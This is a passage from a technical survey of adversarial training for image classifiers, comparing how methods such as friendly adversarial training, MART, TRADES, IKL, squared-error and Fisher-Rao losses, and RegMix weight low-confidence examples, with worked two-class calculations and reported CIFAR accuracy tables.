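Friendly adversarial training weakens the attack instead of changing the weight or the label. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that a full PGD attack can move images so far across the decision boundary that they mix with images of another class, which makes training very difficult. (This is not the group that devised TRADES.) They aim to train on the perturbed image with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies by at least a small margin. In practice, they stop PGD τ steps after the network first gets the image wrong, or after the usual maximum number of steps if it never does.

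The effect on the push depends on the clean prediction. The next table uses the three kinds of example from the first section, with made-up stopping points and τ = 0.

| Kind of example | p | Push after full attack (q = 0.05) | q when the attack stops | Push after early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong already when clean | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Right, but near the boundary | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
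| Confident when clean, broken by the attack | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Early stopping leaves an image unperturbed if the network already misclassifies it, but the image keeps nearly its full influence on training. The method mainly reduces the influence of images that the network classifies correctly until the attack succeeds. It therefore makes low-confidence images easier to learn without giving them much less influence.

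In experiments with several values of τ, clean accuracy fell as τ increased, while robust accuracy rose at first and then levelled off at about τ = 2. Attacks became longer as training went on because fooling the network took more steps, so the method makes training gradually harder without a fixed schedule.

On a WRN-34-10, the friendly version of TRADES at β = 6 had 86.60% clean accuracy and 55.98% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 84.92% and 56.61% for the original. With a training budget of 16/255, the friendly version had 84.39% clean and 57.12% PGD accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network can become robust without losing clean accuracy, but their main comparisons contain no AutoAttack results. In the similar experiment in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, most of the lost robustness showed up only under AutoAttack. The claim that early stopping reduces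 robustness only slightly therefore probably depends on testing with PGD, the weaker attack.

### Multiplying the penalty by p

MART multiplies its KL term by 1 − p. Wu, Sang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing*, do the reverse and multiply the logit pairing penalty by p:

$$\text{classification loss} + \alpha\,p\,\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2^2,$$

where z(x) and z(x′) are the clean and perturbed logits and α sets the strength of the penalty. They started from a comparison of CIFAR-10 test images on a network trained with ordinary logit pairing. Images that survived the attack had an average p of 0.90, and those that were correct only when clean had an average of 0.60. During training, the pairing penalty fell for images that ended up in the first of these groups and rose for the others. Wu and colleagues concluded that the penalty was too strict for the less confident images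 and hindered their classification.

At these averages, the factor p gives the confident group about 1.5 times the weight of the other group, while 1 − p would give it about a quarter. But the two methods apply their factors to different penalties, so the success of one factor would not prove the other wrong. The gradient of the squared logit distance depends on how far the logits move, not on p, so ordinary logit pairing can push very hard on an image with a low p. The KL term's push on the perturbed labelled logit is already limited to βp. Multiplying the logit penalty by p therefore brings it closer to how TRADES treats low-confidence images, whereas MART starts from a KL term and removes most of its weight from confident images.

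The factor p improved robustness slightly. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, it raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 48.60% to 49.74% and under CW from 51.65% to 52.12%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.80% to 82.37%. TRADES reached 52.29% under PGD in the same comparison. The full method also uses a form of dropout that keeps the half of the features with the largest contributions. It matched TRADES under PGD, at 52.38%, but its clean accuracy was 2.3 points lower than that of TRADES. Wu and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. This omission is important because longer attacks had earlier broken a network trained with logit pairing.

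A related idea comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change the result. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) uses a bottom-K loss for low-confidence images. This loss computes cross-entropy on M noisy copies and keeps only the K smallest values. K is random, and on average K/M equals the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy correctly. Suppose that this probability is one half, M is 4, and the losses are 0.2, 0.7, 2.5 and 4.0. A typical K is 2, so training keeps the image but uses only the losses of 0.2 and 0.7, ignoring the two most difficult copies. The noise is random and the guarantee covers L2 perturbations, so this is only an analogy for PGD-AT and TRADES.

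### Reconciling these results with MART

Zou and colleagues found that robustness dropped sharply when they left misclassified images unperturbed, which seems to contradict the gain from pruning. Both results are possible if hard images contain mostly fragile features, as Lee and colleagues suppose. Leaving these images unperturbed could reduce robustness because the network can learn their labels from features an attacker can reverse, while pruning could increase it by removing the images from training. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has tried both treatments on the same images with the same network. It explains the effect of permanent exemption from attack better than that of the temporary exemption in MMA, which did not lower accuracy under PGD.

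Differences in which images the studies selected probably explain little of the disagreement. Zou and colleagues took the 13% that one trained network misclassified, while Lee and colleagues counted errors over many epochs. But both rankings used predictions on clean images, the groups were of similar size, and *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* found that difficulty was highly consistent between networks. DPLS also worked with difficulty scores from several measures, although the size of the gain varied.

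There is clearer evidence that the choice of attack matters. The next table gives the change in CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, in percentage points, at or near the best checkpoint. The stronger attack is AutoAttack for co-teaching and A³ for the rest.

| Change in training | Under PGD | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hardest 10% from PGD-AT | −0.26 | +0.76 |
| Remove the hardest 10% from TRADES | −0.42 | +0.56 |
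| Use co-teaching with PGD-AT | −1.37 | +1.86 |
| Replace TRADES with MART | +0.59 | −1.89 |

MART does better than pruning hard images under PGD but worse under the stronger attacks. Zou and colleagues tested their two groups only with PGD, so their experiment could not have revealed this reversal. The reversal does not always occur, since pruning improved TRADES under both attacks on CIFAR-100. The choice of attack also cannot explain the sharp drop for unperturbed images, because pruning lowered accuracy under PGD by less than half a point.

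The stopping point affects the size of the gain. Removing the 5,000 hardest images improved the A³ accuracy of PGD-AT by 0.8 points in runs that stopped soon after the learning rate fell. In the random-label experiment, which compared networks at the end of training, the gain was 2.7 points, and accuracy under PGD also rose. The two experiments also began pruning at different times, but the larger gain fits the evidence that hard images do harm mainly through robust overfitting. Early stopping prevents much of that harm, so pruning has less to correct.

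Adding DPLS to MART also raised its A³ accuracy, from 52.19% to 53.20%, with almost the same clean accuracy. The two methods can work together because MART puts two kinds of extra pressure on hard images, and DPLS relaxes only one of them. MART's KL term pulls predictions toward the clean prediction, while its boosted cross-entropy pushes for high confidence in the label, which DPLS reduces. Softer labels for misclassified images are therefore compatible with Zou and colleagues' finding that a KL term helps most on those images. The difficulty scores in this test came from a TRADES network. Scores from MART itself raised accuracy only to 52.84%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to MART's weights distorting its measure of difficulty.

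## Can a different measure of disagreement improve on KL divergence?

Reweighting and label smoothing change how much an image counts, but researchers have also replaced the KL formula itself. The best-tested replacements raise AutoAttack accuracy by up to 1.6 points, and some raise clean accuracy by more than that. One replacement has a much stronger effect than KL on the model's predictions for perturbed versions of low-confidence examples, while another has almost no effect on them.

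### How the KL gradient splits in two

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* starts by taking the KL term apart. Write z and z′ for the clean and perturbed logits, and P and Q for the predictions they produce. The gradient on the clean logit of class j follows in four steps:

1. Raising P_k on its own changes KL(P‖Q) at a rate of ln(P_k/Q_k) + 1.
2. Raising the logit z_j raises P_j at a rate of P_j(1 − P_j) and lowers every other P_k at a rate of P_jP_k.
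3. Multiply these rates and add them up over the classes. The 1s cancel because the probabilities always sum to 1, which leaves P_j Σ_k P_k [ln(P_j/Q_j) − ln(P_k/Q_k)].
4. Under softmax, ln(P_j/P_k) equals z_j − z_k, and the same holds for Q and z′.

The result is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k P_jP_k\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big].$$

This is also the gradient of a weighted squared error. For every pair of classes, the error measures how far the attack has changed the gap between their two logits, and it weights the square of that change by P_jP_k. On the perturbed logits, the KL gradient is Q_j − P_j, which is the gradient of cross-entropy with the clean prediction as a soft label. The decoupled (DKL) loss therefore adds the two:

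$$\tfrac14\sum_{j,k}P_jP_k\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_i P_i\ln Q_i.$$

DKL treats three quantities as constants: the weights P_jP_k, the perturbed logits in the squared error, and the soft labels P_i in the cross-entropy. Its value differs from KL's, but its gradients are identical, so training should give the same network. In a CIFAR-100 test, training with KL gave 62.87% clean accuracy and 30.29% AutoAttack accuracy, and training with DKL gave 62.54% and 30.20%. Cui and colleagues later published the same decomposition in their journal paper.

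With two classes, the squared error becomes ½p(1 − p)Δ², where Δ is the drop in log-odds. This is the same expression derived earlier as an approximation to KL for small perturbations, but it gives KL's gradient on the clean logit exactly for attacks of any size.

### Weights set by the prediction itself

Each pair's weight is the product of two probabilities that the network produces for this image. Suppose the first of three classes is correct and the clean prediction is 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The table compares the weights from this prediction with those from a hypothetical average prediction for images of the first class.

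| Pair of classes | Weight from the image's own prediction | Weight from a class average of 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class and second class | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Correct class and third class | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Second and third classes | 0.08 | 0.02 |

With the image's own weights, almost half of its squared error goes towards keeping the gap between two wrong classes stable. The gap between the correct class and the third class hardly counts, although an attacker could exploit it. If the network becomes even more confident in its wrong prediction, all the weights shrink towards zero. They also shrink when a confident prediction is correct, but in that case the network has less left to learn.

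### Two repairs

The improved (IKL) loss changes the squared error in two ways. First, it lets the squared error's gradient reach the perturbed logits, which in plain KL receive a gradient only from the cross-entropy. The squared error in plain KL can therefore reduce disagreement only by moving the clean logits towards the perturbed ones, and in distillation, as noted earlier, it has no effect. Second, IKL weights the squared error by the average prediction for the image's labelled class instead of the image's own probabilities, so all images of one class share the same weights.

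The next table shows the effect on the three two-class cases used throughout, with both multipliers set to 1 and a made-up class average of 0.7 for the correct class.

| Push on the perturbed labelled logit | p = 0.95, q = 0.60 | p = 0.50, q = 0.15 | p = 0.10, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| KL with the gradient let through | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| IKL, with class averages as well | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

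Under IKL, the push on the low-confidence image is more than five times what it is under KL. It is also about half the push on the confident image, up from less than a quarter. KL limits the push to p times the multiplier. IKL removes this limit because its squared error keeps growing with the drop in log-odds, whatever p is.

The repairs have a drawback on the clean side. For the low-confidence image, the pull that lowers the clean logit of the correct class rises from 0.15 to 0.36. Class averages also correct only the weights of a mistaken prediction, so both parts of the loss still draw the perturbed prediction towards the clean one, even when the clean one is wrong. If an attack happens to raise the probability of the correct class from 0.10 to 0.38, KL pushes it back down with a strength of 0.28 and IKL with a strength of 0.63.

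### How much IKL gains

The CIFAR-100 ablation used a WRN-34-10. Its baseline was a strengthened version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights and increases the perturbation budget during training.

| Loss | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| DKL | 62.54 | 30.20 |
| DKL with the gradient let through | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| IKL, with class averages as well | 65.76 | 31.91 |

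In adversarial training, nearly all of the improvement came from the class averages. Letting the gradient through added 0.22 points of robust accuracy, not much more than the 0.09-point difference between two losses with identical gradients. In distillation on ImageNet, letting the gradient through helped more, raising accuracy from 71.03% to 71.80%, and the class averages added only another 0.11 points.

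This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that IKL works by giving low-confidence images more weight. In the two-class example, the first repair alone triples the push on the low-confidence image, bringing it to half that on the confident one, yet in the ablation this repair barely affected accuracy. The class averages also change which pairs of classes count, which a two-class example can't show, and this may matter more. The ablation reports only average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the hard images improved.

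Before averaging the predictions, IKL divides the logits by a temperature τ. Raising τ flattens the probabilities, so that 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1 become 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 at τ = 4. Clean accuracy was 59.99% at τ = 1 and 65.76% at τ = 4, while AutoAttack accuracy was 31.35% and 31.91%. Compared with KL, class averages at τ = 1 gained a point of robust accuracy but lost nearly three points of clean accuracy. The clean gain therefore depends on spreading the weights more evenly across the pairs as well as on having a more reliable prediction.

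It is unclear how much IKL improves clean accuracy over KL. The paper reports 65.76% clean accuracy for IKL in its main results but 63.40% in its tests with other attacks and budgets, although accuracy under AutoAttack is 31.91% in both. The advantage over KL is 2.9 points by the first figure and 0.5 by the second.

The gain in robust accuracy is better supported. IKL beat TRADES by 0.7 points under twenty-step PGD and by 1.6 under AutoAttack, the reverse of the pattern with GAIRAT. It also stayed ahead under AutoAttack at all six budgets from 2/255 to 12/255. This was not guaranteed, because IKL's squared error on logits resembles the penalty in adversarial logit pairing, and longer attacks broke a network trained with that penalty.

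The cleanest comparison replaces only the KL loss in an existing recipe that trains a WRN-28-10 on millions of generated images.

| Data set | Loss | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | KL | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | IKL | 92.16 | 67.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 72.58 | 38.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | IKL | 73.85 | 39.18 |

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, report nearly identical AutoAttack figures for these networks, which they used as teachers. With plenty of data, changing the loss adds about 0.4 points of robust accuracy. The gain is larger without generated data, but part of it may reflect tuning, because the IKL paper reports results for several values of each IKL multiplier and only one result for KL. All of those values beat the KL baseline under AutoAttack.

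### Should predictions be equal across the perturbation ball?

Standard robust losses train the network to give the same probabilities throughout the perturbation ball, the set of inputs within the budget of a given image. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) object to this goal, which is more basic than the weights. They accept that the correct class should stay the same across the ball, but see no reason why the probabilities should.

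Suppose that the animal in a blurry photograph is a cat with probability 0.8, and that in a slightly blurrier version, within the perturbation budget, the probability is 0.7. Training on the first photograph pushes the network to output 0.8 for both images, while training on the second pushes it to output 0.7 for both. The network cannot meet both targets, even though the true probabilities are well defined. By the usual standard, a network that outputs the true probabilities exactly is not optimally robust.

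With p_d for the true label probabilities and p_θ for the network's, the usual robust error is

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big).$$

Pang and colleagues replace x with x′ in the first argument and call the result the self-consistent robust error (SCORE). The network should then match the true probabilities at the perturbed input, and its error is zero if it matches them exactly. They trained a small network on 60,000 points from a one-dimensional, two-class problem where they knew the true probabilities. The network learned a curve that was too smooth when trained with the usual error, but came close to the true curve with SCORE.

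Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, let alone how they change from pixel to pixel. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate these changes with generative methods, but the estimates were too noisy, so they turned to a bound. Let D be a true distance, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For any perturbed input,

$$D\big(p_d(x'),p_\theta(x')\big) \le D\big(p_d(x'),p_d(x)\big) + D\big(p_d(x),p_\theta(x')\big).$$

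Taking the maximum over the ball and averaging over the data shows that SCORE exceeds the usual robust error by at most a constant C, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. Rearranging the same inequality shows that SCORE is at least as large as the difference between C and the usual error. Minimising the usual error therefore helps at first, but once it falls below C, further reductions raise the lower limit on SCORE. In a one-dimensional example with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached about that value, while the usual error kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for robust overfitting, though not a conclusive one.

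How much this matters for CIFAR-10 depends on C. If the true probabilities hardly change under a perturbation of 8/255, C is close to zero, the two errors are nearly equal, and the argument accounts for very little of the usual drop in clean accuracy. People barely notice such perturbations, which suggests that C is small for clear photographs, but some photographs are ambiguous. Pang and colleagues say that C cannot be computed precisely in practice. They also accept that a shortage of data can cause a trade-off even under SCORE.

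### Squared error on probabilities

KL is asymmetric and breaks the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance and the bound does not cover it directly. Training with plain distances worked poorly. With PGD-AT, for example, the sum of absolute differences reached at most 70.02% clean accuracy across three learning rates. Pang and colleagues therefore square the straight-line distance between the two predictions, which keeps a version of the bound. Their loss compares probabilities, whereas the squared error in IKL compares logits.

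This makes a large difference to low-confidence examples. With two classes, the squared error is 2(p − q)², and q rises at a rate of q(1 − q) as the perturbed log-odds rise. The push on the perturbed logit is therefore

$$4q(1-q)\,(p-q),$$

which is the KL push multiplied by 4q(1 − q). This factor is 1 at q = 0.5 and falls towards zero at both ends. For the confident image with q = 0.60 it is 0.96, so the push hardly changes. For the low-confidence image with q = 0.02 it is 0.08, and the push falls from 0.08 to 0.006. In PGD-AT, the same factor multiplies 1 − q. Cross-entropy pushes the low-confidence image about 2.5 times as hard as the confident one, whereas squared error gives it only a fifth of the confident image's push.

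In explaining why networks train badly with plain distances, Pang and colleagues point out that the logarithm in KL can make its gradients focus on examples the network has not yet learned. Squaring the distance makes the gradient grow with the gap between the predictions, but it doesn't restore that focus.

They compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 over five runs. For PGD-AT, KL means ordinary cross-entropy.

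| Method | Loss | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | KL | 82.46 | 48.39 |
| PGD-AT | Squared error | 82.13 | 49.41 |
| PGD-AT | Squared error, clipped | 82.80 | 49.63 |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47 | 49.14 |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 | 49.44 |
| TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75 | 49.57 |

Without clipping, which applies a threshold to the loss values, PGD-AT gained one point of robust accuracy, and TRADES gained two points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy. The first two gains are several times the variation between runs, but the 0.3-point gain is within that variation.

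The runs shared an architecture, weight decay and length of training. Their learning rates differed because Pang and colleagues chose them to suit each loss. Both TRADES versions used β = 6, but this doesn't make the two penalties equally strong. Because 4q(1 − q) never exceeds 1, squared error never pushes the perturbed logit harder than KL does. Some of the extra clean accuracy may therefore come from the weaker penalty. However, lowering β normally reduces robustness, and AutoAttack accuracy didn't fall, so the weaker penalty probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

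With a million generated images and a WRN-28-10, squared error was not very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 89.28% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.65 points. At β = 4, squared error reached 88.10% clean and 61.51% AutoAttack accuracy, against 85.97% and 60.73% for an earlier KL network of the same design. The KL network probably had an advantage, because it had trained for twice as many epochs with larger batches, which Pang and colleagues expect to help. On the much larger WRN-70-16, squared error at β = 4 improved on KL by only 0.16 points under AutoAttack and by 1.6 points in clean accuracy.

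IKL and squared error both improve on KL under AutoAttack, but IKL gives low-confidence images more weight than KL does, while squared error gives them almost none. The weight given to these images therefore cannot be a common cause of the two improvements.

### Why TRADES may be easier to optimise

*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* keeps KL and uses geometry to explain why TRADES is easier to train with than PGD-AT. The Bregman divergence from a to b is the height of a convex curve at a above the curve's tangent at b. If the curve is negative entropy, Σ a_i ln a_i, this height is KL(a‖b). PGD-AT measures one gap, from the label to the perturbed prediction, while TRADES measures two shorter ones, from the label to the clean prediction and from the clean prediction to the perturbed one.

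The paper proves that when the middle point lies on the straight line between the ends, the two shorter gaps add up to no more than the long one. With two classes and q below p, the clean prediction always lies between the label and the perturbed prediction, so

$$-\ln q \;\ge\; -\ln p + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The difference between the two sides simplifies to (1 − p)Δ, which is 0.13 for the confident image, 0.87 for the one at even odds and 1.53 for the low-confidence one. At β = 1, the TRADES loss is lower mainly because it penalizes low-confidence images less.

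TRADES normally runs at a higher β, and then the inequality can fail:

| Loss | p = 0.95, q = 0.60 | p = 0.50, q = 0.15 | p = 0.10, q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 0.51 | 1.90 | 3.91 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 2.39 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 2.05 | 2.71 | 2.81 |

At β = 6, only the low-confidence image still has a lower loss under TRADES. The inequality also reverses if the attack raises q above p, and with more classes it may not hold because the clean prediction can lie off the line. A low loss is also not necessarily easy to minimise. The analysis is best read as a source of ideas, and the paper derives two methods from it.

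Friendly adversarial interpolation training (FAIT) splits the KL term again. It saves an intermediate image x* from the PGD run, with prediction P*, and replaces KL(P‖Q) with KL(P‖P*) + KL(P*‖Q). If the attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.10 to 0.05 and then to 0.02, KL pushes that class's final logit up by 0.08. Ignoring the gradients that flow through the two targets, FAIT pushes the intermediate logit up by 0.05 and the final one by 0.03. The total is the same, so FAIT divides the push on a low-confidence example into smaller steps without increasing it.

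Maximum entropy regularisation (MER) rewards spread-out predictions. Suppose two networks make the same decisions, but an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.85 in one and from 0.70 to 0.60 in the other. The KL divergence is 0.051 in the first and 0.022 in the second, so the less confident network has less disagreement to remove. The cross-entropy version of TRADES rewards confidence instead, so MER does less to make the network certain of its mistakes.

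The paper reports that raising β above 9 in ordinary TRADES kept lowering clean accuracy without further improving robustness. It also reports that FAIT and MER tolerate a larger β and reach higher AutoAttack accuracy than TRADES with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

### Distance along the curve of predictions

Picot and colleagues replace the KL term in TRADES with the square of the Fisher-Rao distance. This is the length of the shortest path from one prediction to the other, where each small step counts for more if it makes the two distributions easier to tell apart. For two classes, their formula is equivalent to

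$$d = 2\,\big|\arcsin\sqrt{p}-\arcsin\sqrt{q}\,\big|.$$

The distance is the same in both directions and cannot exceed π, whereas KL has no upper limit. For small perturbations, d² is about p(1 − p)Δ², twice the approximation for KL. Adjusting β then makes the two penalties interchangeable, so the choice between them makes no difference to low-confidence images. Any advantage over KL has to come from larger changes in the prediction.

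In the case with p = 0.10, half the squared Fisher-Rao distance pushes the perturbed logit up by 0.05, compared with 0.08 for KL. For the confident image, the push is 0.45, compared with 0.35 for KL. Under a strong attack, Fisher-Rao therefore gives low-confidence examples less weight than KL does, but the shift is much smaller than with squared error on probabilities.

Picot and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on normally distributed data, their loss can reach every Pareto-optimal combination of clean and robust accuracy, where neither can rise without the other falling. They report that competing losses miss some of these combinations. With neural networks, they report up to roughly two points more robust accuracy than with KL. Against the best competing methods, the gain was at most one point in clean and robust accuracy together, with 20% less training time. These accuracy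 gains are best cases, and changing the weight decay or the stopping point can make at least as much difference.

### Unequal weights on the two directions

*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) penalises KL divergence in both directions, with different weights. The method builds on FGSM-PGK, a fast form of adversarial training that starts each attack from perturbations saved in earlier epochs. FGSM-PGK penalises the squared distance between the initial prediction, made before the gradient step, and the final prediction, made after it. Liu and Ojha object that this treats both predictions alike. Their main term draws the final prediction towards the initial one. An auxiliary term, usually with about half the weight, draws the initial prediction towards the final one. A third term, with about the same weight as the auxiliary term, draws the final prediction towards the prediction on the clean example.

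If p now stands for the probability at the initial perturbation, adding half of the reverse divergence to KL raises the push from 0.35 to 0.65 in the first case, from 0.35 to 0.46 in the second and from 0.08 to 0.10 in the third. The push on the low-confidence image rises slightly, but it falls from 23% to 15% of the push on the confident one. As in PGD-AT, training on such an image has to rely on the cross-entropy with its label.

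Liu and Ojha also tried to correct targets that pointed to the wrong class, by adjusting the clean or adversarial probabilities so that the correct class came first. Robust accuracy fell, and they suspect that such fixed corrections make the network overconfident. The KL term can train the network to copy wrong clean predictions, and this result is a reason to be wary of correcting them directly. It may also help to explain why IKL does well while correcting only the weights.

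With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RegMix reached 57.46% accuracy under ten-step PGD, 1.38 points above FGSM-PGK with the same optimiser and learning rate. Liu and Ojha report that RegMix was also more accurate than FGSM-PGK under AutoAttack. The comparison shows an improvement over squared distance in fast training, but does not show one over the KL term in TRADES.

### Attacks that maximise both losses

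A loss can also change which perturbed images the network sees. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, searches for perturbations that maximise cross-entropy with the label plus KL from the clean prediction. With two classes, the gradient of this sum with respect to the perturbed log-odds is

$$(q-1)+(q-p) = 2q-(1+p).$$

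On the clean image, where q = p, the gradient is p − 1, which is negative for any p below 1. The first step therefore lowers the probability of the correct class, and the attack doesn't need random noise to get started, unlike the TRADES attack. If the attack can move the log-odds equally far in either direction, lowering them always gives the larger sum.

For images that the network already misclassifies, the combined attack therefore avoids the push away from the label that the TRADES attack can cause. However, the KL term's push towards the label still cannot exceed βp.
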